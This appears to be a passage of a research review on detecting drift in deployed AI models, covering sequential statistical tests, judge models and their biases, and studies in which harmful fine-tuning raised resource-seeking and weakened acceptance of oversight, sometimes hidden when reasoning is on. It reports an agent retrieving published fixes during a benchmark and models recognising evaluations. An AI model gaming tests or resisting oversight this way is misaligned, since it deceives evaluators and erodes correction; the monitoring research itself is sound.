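An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the monitor can check after every observation without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. A simple version, which tests whether the pass rate has fallen below 90%, starts the evidence at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.95, each failure multiplies it by 1.45, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 20. Two passes and a failure give 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.45 ≈ 1.31. Nine failures in a row from the start would set off the alarm.

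These multipliers make a fair bet against the model. If the true pass rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1,

so a gambler who starts with $1 neither gains nor loses on average. Suppose many gamblers play this game, and each stops on reaching $20. If more than 5% of them got there, their winnings alone would average more than $1 per player, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the model passes more than 90% of items, the bet is worse than fair and false alarms are even less likely. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the general version. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), with up to 500 looks at the data, the false-alarm rate was 4.2%.

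If the true pass rate falls to 70%, the evidence tends to grow. The average change in its logarithm per item is

0.7 × ln 0.95 + 0.3 × ln 1.45 ≈ 0.076.

Reaching 20 requires a total of ln 20, about 3.0, so detection takes about 40 items. A fall to 80% takes about 90. But at 88% the average log change is slightly negative, so the monitor may never detect the decline. With smaller bets, such as multipliers of 0.99 and 1.09, which are also fair at 90%, detecting a fall to 88% takes about 2,000 items. If the size of the decline is unknown, the monitor can split its starting $1 among several sizes of bet and track the total, which is still an e-process.

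The same idea works for paired questions. Each loss could multiply the evidence by 4/3 and each gain by 2/3, which leaves the evidence unchanged on average if losses and gains are equally likely. If two-thirds of flips are losses, as in the earlier example, the alarm typically goes off after about 53 flips, or around 880 questions when 6% of answers flip. This isn't directly comparable with the one-off test's 1,170 questions, because that number was chosen to give 80% power and this one is a typical time.

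An e-process is slow to react when a model declines after a long healthy period. After 1,000 items at exactly 90%, the evidence in the first example will typically have shrunk to about 0.0001, and a fall to 70% then takes about 160 items to detect instead of 40. A floor like CUSUM's would prevent the shrinkage, but *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the result is no longer strictly an e-process, so it loses the lifetime guarantee. Committing to an end date can also speed up detection. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the alarm threshold can then be set below 20.

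The guarantee also assumes that a healthy model has at least a 90% chance of passing each item, whatever its results on earlier items. A run of unusually hard questions breaks this assumption, as do near-identical questions that the model tends to pass or fail together. The safest approach is to draw items at random from a large pool and use each one once.

### What a fixed test misses

A decline may affect only one kind of request. The Llama 8B model with 8-bit weights scored just 0.11 points lower overall, but on a benchmark of 1,192 hard science questions it lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. Only the max-drop test detected this decline, not the pooled test.

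Testing each kind of request separately requires enough questions of each kind. Suppose a 1,000-question exam covers twenty subjects with 50 questions each. Even with a test that looks only for declines, the p-value for a subject drops below 5% only if the model gets at least five questions wrong that it used to get right, a fall of ten points, and improves on none. Correcting for testing twenty subjects raises that minimum to nine questions. No statistical method can detect a decline in a subject the exam leaves out. Developers therefore often write small tests for the behaviours they care about most. According to Anthropic, the team behind Claude Code, a coding agent, began with narrow tests of behaviours such as concision and file editing.

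Test questions can also enter a model's training data, and a monitor that sends the same test every day gives the provider a copy of the questions. A new version trained on the answers may keep its old score while getting worse at everything else. Agents can also look up answers during the test. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, examined Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a public set of software tasks, and found that the model had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

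The answer key can be wrong as well. OpenAI audited the same benchmark, and its automated check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. If a faulty task rejects every correct solution, the model fails it both before and after a decline, so including the task makes testing more expensive without helping to detect the decline.

Keeping questions private and replacing them regularly reduces the risk of leaks, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. A monitor can check for this by running both sets together for a while. If the score holds on the old set but falls on the new one, the monitor can give the new set to the earlier version of the model, where that version is still available. If the earlier version scores just as low, the new questions are harder. If it scores higher, the model has probably declined and the old questions have probably leaked.

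## How small a change can one model detect in another's behaviour?

At best, one model can detect a shift of about three percentage points in another's behaviour using a few hundred replies, though six to eleven points is more typical. These figures come from small open models. The same test can miss a shift of thirty points if it runs the model with the wrong settings.

A monitor can check a model's maths and code against an answer key, but no key exists for whether the model tends to accept being shut down. To measure tendencies like this, the monitor can question the model and have a judge label the replies. In October 2026 Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford University, published one of the few attempts to measure how precise this method is. Kaplan changed two models by known amounts and checked whether the judge's labels changed too.

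### Questions, labels and doses

Thirty questions each test one tendency related to oversight, such as whether the model would let its operator stop or modify it. Another thirty test self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. Every question comes in six paraphrases, so each set has 180 prompts. A third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, without paraphrases.

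A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judges each reply by sorting it into one of a few categories. For self-interest, the categories are seeking the extra resource, declining it and hedging, and only declining counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies.

To check these labels, two reviewers labelled 60 replies without seeing the judge's answers. The judge agreed with them on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, and on 71 of 72 replies in a separate check of refusals. This agreement is reassuring, but one reviewer was an AI assistant and the other, Kaplan, labelled only 20 of the 60 replies. Kaplan also describes the judge as coming from a different family than the models under test, but one of them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is from the same family as the judge. Models from one family may share mistakes, so the Llama results deserve a little more caution.

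The other model tested is Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Every version trained on the same questions for the same amount of time, so only the harmful share differed. Earlier research had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

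The main comparisons use the version trained on 0% harmful data as the baseline, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when every training answer is correct. Llama's 0% version refused harmful requests 19 percentage points less often than the original model.

### The smallest detectable change

For the null test, Kaplan had each version answer every prompt twice, across 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case on oversight and in none on harmful requests.

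The null test measures only noise, so a judge that labelled every reply aligned would pass it. Kaplan therefore also needed to test the judge on a known change. Training on 100% harmful advice lowered Qwen's aligned rate on self-interest by 12 points with reasoning on (95% interval 8 to 17), so the judge does respond to a real change.

The table gives the minimum detectable drift in percentage points for some of the comparisons, at the usual 80% power.

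| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% vs 0% harmful data | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 0% harmful data vs original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% vs 0% harmful data | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% harmful data vs original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most precise when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. With reasoning on, Qwen is aligned on about 95% of self-interest prompts, so the variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Llama is aligned on about 63%, which gives a variance of 0.23. The test is least precise on the harmful-request set because that set has so few prompts.

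Detecting a five-point drift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. Changes in very rare behaviour are even harder to detect. In Kaplan's example of a safety test, distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model, but a well-known test of emergent misalignment has only eight questions.

Combining several tendencies into one score can also hide a change. In a pilot covering seven tendencies, training on 100% harmful data changed the overall aligned rate by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan picked self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had changed most in the pilot, and wrote new questions for both so that a lucky choice of questions couldn't produce the result again.

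### Why more questions help more than a better judge

When the judge labelled the same 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels did not change. The model under test is much less consistent. In the six self-interest comparisons that Kaplan analysed, the judge caused 2% to 16% of the variability and the model's own randomness caused 73% to 96%. The rest came from differences between versions that varied from one question to the next.

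In the case where the judge accounted for the largest share of the variance, the minimum detectable drift was 3.2 points. A perfectly consistent judge would remove 16% of the variance, which lowers the minimum to 3.2 × √0.84, or about 2.9 points. Adding six questions to the original 30 would do the same, and doubling the number to 60 would lower the minimum to 2.3 points.

This calculation only accounts for random error. A judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no noise, so it looks excellent here, and asking more questions won't correct the mistake.

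### Judging the quality of compressed models

The method comes from an earlier study by Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers from 1 to 7 instead of sorting them into categories. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 220 prompts covering English prose, Chinese prose, programming, arithmetic and harder problems. For each prompt, Kaplan compared the rating of one answer from an altered model with the average rating of two answers from the original.

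The study has two null tests. One compares the two original answers with each other. The other uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens for the full model to accept or reject. The strict version of this method produces outputs with exactly the same probabilities as the full model, so a lower rating points to a fault in the experiment. This test exposed two faults during development. On Llama, it also showed an unexplained 0.14-point fall in the rating, with an interval that just excluded zero.

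Kaplan chose 0.3 rating points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Storing Qwen's weights in 4 bits changed its average rating by +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12. The whole interval lies within 0.3 points of zero, so this is evidence that any loss is small, which is a stronger result than failing to find one. Kübler and colleagues did find small accuracy losses in some 4-bit models, but the results are compatible because they used thousands of questions and could detect much smaller changes.

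When reduced to 3-bit precision, Qwen lost 0.70 points overall and Llama lost 1.84. Qwen lost only 0.09 points on arithmetic, so a monitor that tested only arithmetic would have missed nearly all of its decline. It lost 0.46 on English prose, 0.91 on Chinese prose and 1.11 on the harder problems.

Here too the judge added little noise. For Qwen, the random error in its ratings of the same text had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, compared with 0.94 for ratings of fresh answers from the same model. The judge's error accounted for 8% of the variance for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Where Kaplan could check answers automatically, the judge never gave a 6 or 7 to one that failed. The prose answers had no such check, so confidence in their ratings rests mainly on two other AI judges, which ranked the altered versions in the same order.

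### A 30-point shift hidden by reasoning

In the October study, Qwen with reasoning on seemed to resist harmful training until harmful answers made up nearly all of the data. When they made up 75%, its self-interest score was 1.2 points below the baseline (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). When Kaplan switched off reasoning and asked the same version again, the score was 30 points below the baseline.

| Harmful share of Qwen's training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal reading (share of full shift) |
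|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

Llama, which has no reasoning phase, moved by 19 points with 75% harmful data and by 31 points with 100%. A second type of judge, which rated Qwen's replies from 1 to 7, also found no change with 75% harmful data and reasoning on.

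The setting with the finest resolution in the earlier table therefore missed one of the largest changes in the study. A minimum detectable drift of 3.2 points applies only to changes that show up in the answers, and the chosen setting can keep some changes from showing up there.

The internal readings use a method from other researchers, which finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates power-seeking replies from others, then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model in that direction. At 75% harmful data, the reading had made 71% of its full shift, and so had self-interest measured with reasoning off. The match is a bit less impressive because Kaplan also took the readings with reasoning off. The readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so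 a monitor using only this signal could easily raise a false alarm.

Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, although that limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Kaplan also tried replacing the reasoning with filler. A passage about planning a trip to Kyoto didn't work, because most of the answers were then about the trip. Rows of dots, or one repeated sentence, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15. So simply having text before the answer may explain part of the effect, but that result is less certain.

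Kaplan also had the judge label the reasoning, and it found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. This is evidence against the explanation that the model was hiding bad intentions behind good answers. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers when it responds directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training another chance to influence the answer. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help separate these explanations, but Kaplan hasn't done that yet.

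The 90% threshold is unlikely to be a general rule. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's performance and safety fell sharply when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect.

### Choosing the settings to test

Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, since operators often shorten or disable it to save money. Testing only with reasoning off can miss problems, because some models behave less safely with it on. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, an earlier family, and found that turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, depending on the model's size. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found a larger effect in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose rate of misaligned answers on one safety test rose from 8% to 23% with reasoning on.

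Other results are mixed. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the smallest and largest ones riskier. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same safety label when reasoning was switched on. These studies compare how safe models are with reasoning on and off, whereas Kaplan tests which setting reveals a change from an earlier version, so they don't contradict Kaplan's result. But they make it hard to predict which setting will reveal a problem.

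The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary chat and insecure computer code. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the code it had trained on, 25% were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with harmless recipes for other food. It behaved well unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

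A monitor can't test every combination, so it makes sense to start with the settings and prompt formats that customers use. The rules for unfinished replies also matter. With reasoning on, Kaplan's main experiments discarded any reply that used up its 8,000 tokens without reaching an answer, and asked again up to three times. In a later run that cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% version showed a drift of 4.4 points, so retrying had probably hidden part of the change in the main experiments.

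Adding settings also makes each test less sensitive. Two reasoning settings and three sets of questions make six tests, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises the smallest drift each test can detect by about a quarter.

### When a judge's biases cancel

Kaplan is only partly right that a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it monitors. Kaplan reasons that if the judge makes the same errors before and after an update, those errors cancel when it compares the two versions.

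Suppose a share p of a model's replies is truly bad. The judge wrongly labels a share α of the good replies as bad, and misses a share β of the bad ones. The share it reports as bad is then

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p.

If α and β stay the same, the constant α drops out of the comparison and

change in q = (1 − α − β) × change in p.

The judge's errors cancel exactly if the model hasn't changed, but otherwise they make the measured change smaller than the true one. The direction is still right as long as α and β add up to less than 1. Kaplan's judge of medical answers, for example, labelled every known correct answer safe but detected only 77% of the known harmful ones. If it missed the same share of Qwen's harmful answers, the 42% in the earlier table should be about 55%.

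An update can also change the judge's error rates, which is a bigger problem. Suppose 10% of replies are bad both before and after the update, and the judge always misses a fifth of them. Before the update, it wrongly flags 5% of good replies, so it reports 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5% of replies as bad. The update makes the model wordier, and the judge now wrongly flags 12% of good replies. It therefore reports 18.8%, an apparent decline of more than six percentage points, although the model is no worse. Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that biases cancel, but that test compares a model with itself, so the error rates are bound to match and the test can't detect this problem.

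Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not just the Scorer*, found a gap of about this size in real data. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged replies that made unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the good replies, depending on the wording of the follow-up prompt. For one pair of prompts, the scorer measured a difference of 9.3 points, while a second AI rater measured 2.3. Crayton compared prompts rather than versions of a model and had no human labels, but the same algebra applies to a model update.

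A judge's errors can reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that had known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because they were much worse at recognising correct and incorrect answers from Gemma than from Qwen. Two versions of one model will usually resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, but anyone monitoring a model should still check the judge's accuracy on both versions by having people label a sample of replies from each.

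That reduces the savings from using a judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correcting its bias can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. So the judge's capability matters more than Kaplan's argument implies.

The monitor also has to use the same judge throughout. In Kaplan's compression study, Claude Opus 5 rated the same Qwen answers 0.36 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Switching from Sonnet to Opus between two checks would have looked like a decline larger than the 0.3 points Kaplan considered important.

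A judge whose errors stay constant can still miss a change if it can't recognise that kind of change or if no question tests for it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that storing a model's cache in 3 or 4 bits made its refusals of harmful requests collapse, while the usual measures of serving performance looked normal. Kaplan's compression study used one of the same models, but it compressed the weights and included no harmful requests. A compressed model that had stopped refusing harmful requests could still get full marks on a similar test of answer quality.

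Scores near the top of the scale also hide subtle differences. With reasoning on, the 1-to-7 judge gave a 7 to 97% of the baseline's self-interest replies in the October study, which left almost no room to score an improvement. Clear mistakes can still lower the score. In the compression study, Kaplan writes that the judge couldn't assess arithmetic because the original always scored 7, but the judge rated all nine wrong arithmetic answers between 1 and 4. Harder questions would leave more room for scores to rise or fall.

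Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even a perfect judge would be labelling unrepresentative replies. Two judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Replies to the most test-like questions didn't drift any less than replies to the others, which suggests that recognition had little effect here. But Kaplan's fine-tuning gave the models no reason to hide anything, so we can infer little from this about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. Kaplan also cites a case of an outside evaluator declining to issue an assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

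### From small models to live services

The precision figures assume that nothing else changes between the two measurements. When Kaplan ran the original Qwen on a later server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower than on the first server, with a 95% interval that excluded zero (−5.6 to −0.3). This false alarm was about as large as the best minimum detectable drift. The null tests missed it, presumably because each one took both samples on the same server. The difference almost vanished when Kaplan excluded replies in which the model misunderstood the question and took no position, so the judge's handling of such replies may have contributed. The 30-point shift was still 27.5 points after the same exclusion.

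Someone monitoring a commercial service also has no equivalent of the 0% version, which let Kaplan separate the effect of harmful data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan is the sole author of both studies, which cover only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the October study, most shares of harmful data were tested with only one training run each. Kaplan also induced all the drift deliberately by fine-tuning, so we don't know how well the method would detect an ordinary provider update. No one seems to have replicated the results independently yet. In the closest earlier experiment, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-32B on harmful medical advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. That fits Kaplan's result at 100% harmful data, but they didn't try mixing in harmless data or testing with reasoning off, so we don't know whether reasoning hides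 as much of the drift in larger models.

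## What does agreement between models reveal, and which errors does it hide?

Disagreement between models is good evidence that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. If two models disagree on 30% of questions that each have a single right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. If they agree on everything, their error rates are equal, but both could be wrong on half the questions. A monitor without an answer key can therefore use disagreement to detect errors, but it will miss mistakes that all the models share.

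### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Most of this work began with classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories. A classifier usually does worse on data unlike its training data, and measuring the drop directly means labelling enough of the new data, which is expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to estimate accuracy on the new data without labelling it.

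They compared large collections of neural networks, more than 150 for most datasets. They plotted each network's accuracy on the original data against its accuracy on the new data, and for many datasets the points fell almost on a straight line. They then took pairs of networks and plotted how often the two gave the same label, again on the original data and on the new data. These points fell on nearly the same line. Since measuring agreement takes no labels, anyone can fit the line to agreement and then use it to convert a known accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data:

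Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the line straighter. The CIFAR-10 dataset contains small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later reproduction with new photographs. Agreement between networks on these two sets gives a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network that is 95% accurate on the old photographs, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the right-hand side is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 ≈ 1.205, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on the new photographs. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

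The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of this method and of a cruder one that uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate.

| New data | Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement rate used as accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images from other times and places | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Reproduced photographs (ImageNetV2) | 2.1 | 6.7 |
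| Wildlife camera images | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 5.5 | 6.8 |

In the last two rows the agreement points don't form a clear line, so a user could tell without any labels that the estimates were unreliable. Few other label-free methods include such a warning. The method needs labelled original data and at least three networks, although copies saved at different stages of a single training run work almost as well. The pattern has been observed but not proved, and the two lines don't match for older kinds of classifier such as random forests.

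### Classifiers trained to disagree

Baek's team used whatever disagreement the networks happened to have. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) instead presents a test, the Detectron, that trains classifiers to disagree. It starts with the deployed classifier and a small batch of new, unlabelled items. It then trains further classifiers to match the deployed one on the original training data but give different labels to as many of the new items as possible.

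A classifier that matches the deployed one on the training data has little room to disagree with it on new items that resemble that data. Disagreeing is easy when the new items are different, because the training data don't determine the right labels for them. The deployed classifier's own answers on such items deserve little trust. Ginsberg and colleagues weight the training so that matching on one old item counts for more than disagreeing on every new item. They also run the procedure 100 times on fresh items from the original source, and raise an alarm only if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those runs.

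Retraining for every check takes a lot of computation and requires keeping the training data, which may include private medical records. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a method called D3M. The method trains the classifier so that its last layer describes a range of plausible versions of the classifier instead of a single one. The monitor samples many versions, finds the one that disagrees most with the classifier's average prediction, and compares that disagreement rate with the rates it recorded before deployment.

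The table shows how often each method detected a shift that lowered accuracy. The Detectron figures are for its stronger variant, which measures how uncertain the group of classifiers is.

| Data | New items | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 45% | 38% |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 100% | 69% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 10 | 35% | 40% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 50 | 92% | 74% |
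| Tissue images | 10 | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 100% | 99% |

Nguyen and colleagues say D3M and Detectron perform similarly, but their comparison favours D3M. They allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, whereas their Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported for its weaker variant at 5%. D3M's results on the heart-disease records also varied widely between runs.

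D3M did well on two tests that are closer to real monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model's accuracy barely changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. A monitor that flagged every change in the patients would have failed this test. When they instead trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop.

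Both methods look for changes in the inputs to a fixed model. Ginsberg and colleagues assume that the right answer to a given input stays the same, and say that no other kind of shift can be identified without labels. This assumption excludes knowledge drift, where the right answer changes. When Pennsylvania gets a new governor, the question about who governs it is worded the same way, and outdated models can all agree on the old name.

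### What works for language models

Agreement-on-the-line requires models that make different mistakes, which is harder to achieve with language models because developers often fine-tune many versions from the same base model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on 450 fine-tuned versions of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. Versions that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples agreed too often on new data, which made the accuracy estimates too optimistic. Starting each version's final layer from different random numbers largely fixed this. On questions about Reddit posts, the average relative error of the estimates was 3.5% with random final layers, 9.6% with different orders and 13.9% with different selections.

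These models chose a category or picked out a passage of text. Chat models write free text, and two correct answers can use different words, so it is harder to say when they agree. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, get around this by having a second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer. They compute

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the verifier gives to token t. A one-token answer scores 2 if the verifier gives it a 50% probability and 100 if the verifier gives it 1%. In their example, a model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the verifier gives that year a low probability.

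On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this score detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty, so a second model can catch errors that the first model's probabilities miss. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct gave an AUROC of only 0.52. On school maths problems, the probability score reached 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers reached 0.90, but required more computation.

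Gorbett and Jana suggest using the score to monitor deployed models, but they tested it on individual answers from models with at most 8 billion parameters and didn't follow any model over time. They also note that the score rises when an answer uses wording the verifier wouldn't have used. An update that only changed a model's style could therefore raise the average score and look like a decline in performance.

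### When models share mistakes

A second model can't catch an error it would make itself. Gorbett and Jana found that when Qwen 7B checked trivia answers from Mistral 7B, a model of nearly equal accuracy, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty predicted its errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.85. Across all model pairs tested on trivia, the average AUROC was 0.78 when the verifier was much more accurate than the first model and 0.59 when it was only slightly more accurate. On MMLU, the accuracy gap made no difference, and pairing models of the same size from different families worked well.

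*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. Including questions they both get right would make any two accurate models look alike. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes are more likely to be shared. Part of the reason may be that some wrong options are nearly right, so capable models are more likely to choose them.

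Models used as judges are known to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that they also give higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble theirs. If a judge is used for monitoring, an update could therefore raise a model's score by making it more like the judge, without making it any better.

A judge can record an improvement as a decline. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for a judge that marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose a model gets right every question that the judge gets right. When the model makes a mistake, the judge is also wrong and both give the same answer, so the judge marks the mistake as correct. If an update fixes the mistake, the judge marks the new answer wrong and the model's score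 falls. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but the ranking was still badly scrambled when Dorner and colleagues marked ten of the best models of July 2024 against answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU.

High agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out either. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers, its average score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. In the worst case, it is too high by that amount for one version of a model and too low by that amount for the next, so the difference between the two scores is certain to be in the right direction only if it exceeds 2(1 − r). A two-point fall meets that condition only if agreement is above 99%. The worst case is unlikely for two similar versions of one model, because much of the bias should cancel, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

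Models are likely to make errors in specialist subjects such as law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. Weak legal knowledge is a plausible cause, though one exam can't establish it.

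### What a panel of judges adds

Several judges are better than one only to the extent that they make different errors. If n judges make independent errors of similar size, averaging their scores divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the panel is only as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7. Averaging also does nothing about a bias that all the judges share.

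Majority votes have the same problem. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If their votes have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is right only 81% of the time under a standard model of correlated votes.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured these correlations for eight judges, four of them Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four of them successive releases of MiniMax M2. One of their tests was LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges about which is better. They first built juries by asking a single judge several times with some randomness. The error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 judge count as about 1.05 votes at most, and five from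 a MiniMax judge count as about 1.3 to 1.4.

The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. This fits Kaplan's finding that a judge nearly always gives the same label when asked again. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar, and allowing for the correlation reduced the typical error to 0.8 points. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent, so using judges from several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

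The audit also tested for two well-known biases, order and length. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict 32% of the time, and the MiniMax judges did so 12% to 15% of the time. Their measure of length bias, based on adding harmless filler to an answer, was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax. More accurate judges were generally less biased, but the newest MiniMax model still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. A monitor can cancel much of the order effect by asking in both orders. Length bias is harder to correct because an update can make every answer longer.

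Bigger or newer judges were often no better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases. After correction for multiple testing, only two showed a clear gain, both for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 over the 1.7-billion version. On PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, the 32-billion model was right 76.9% of the time and the 1.7-billion model 77.9%. The best judge also differed between datasets, so it makes sense to test a judge on the kind of answers it will score.

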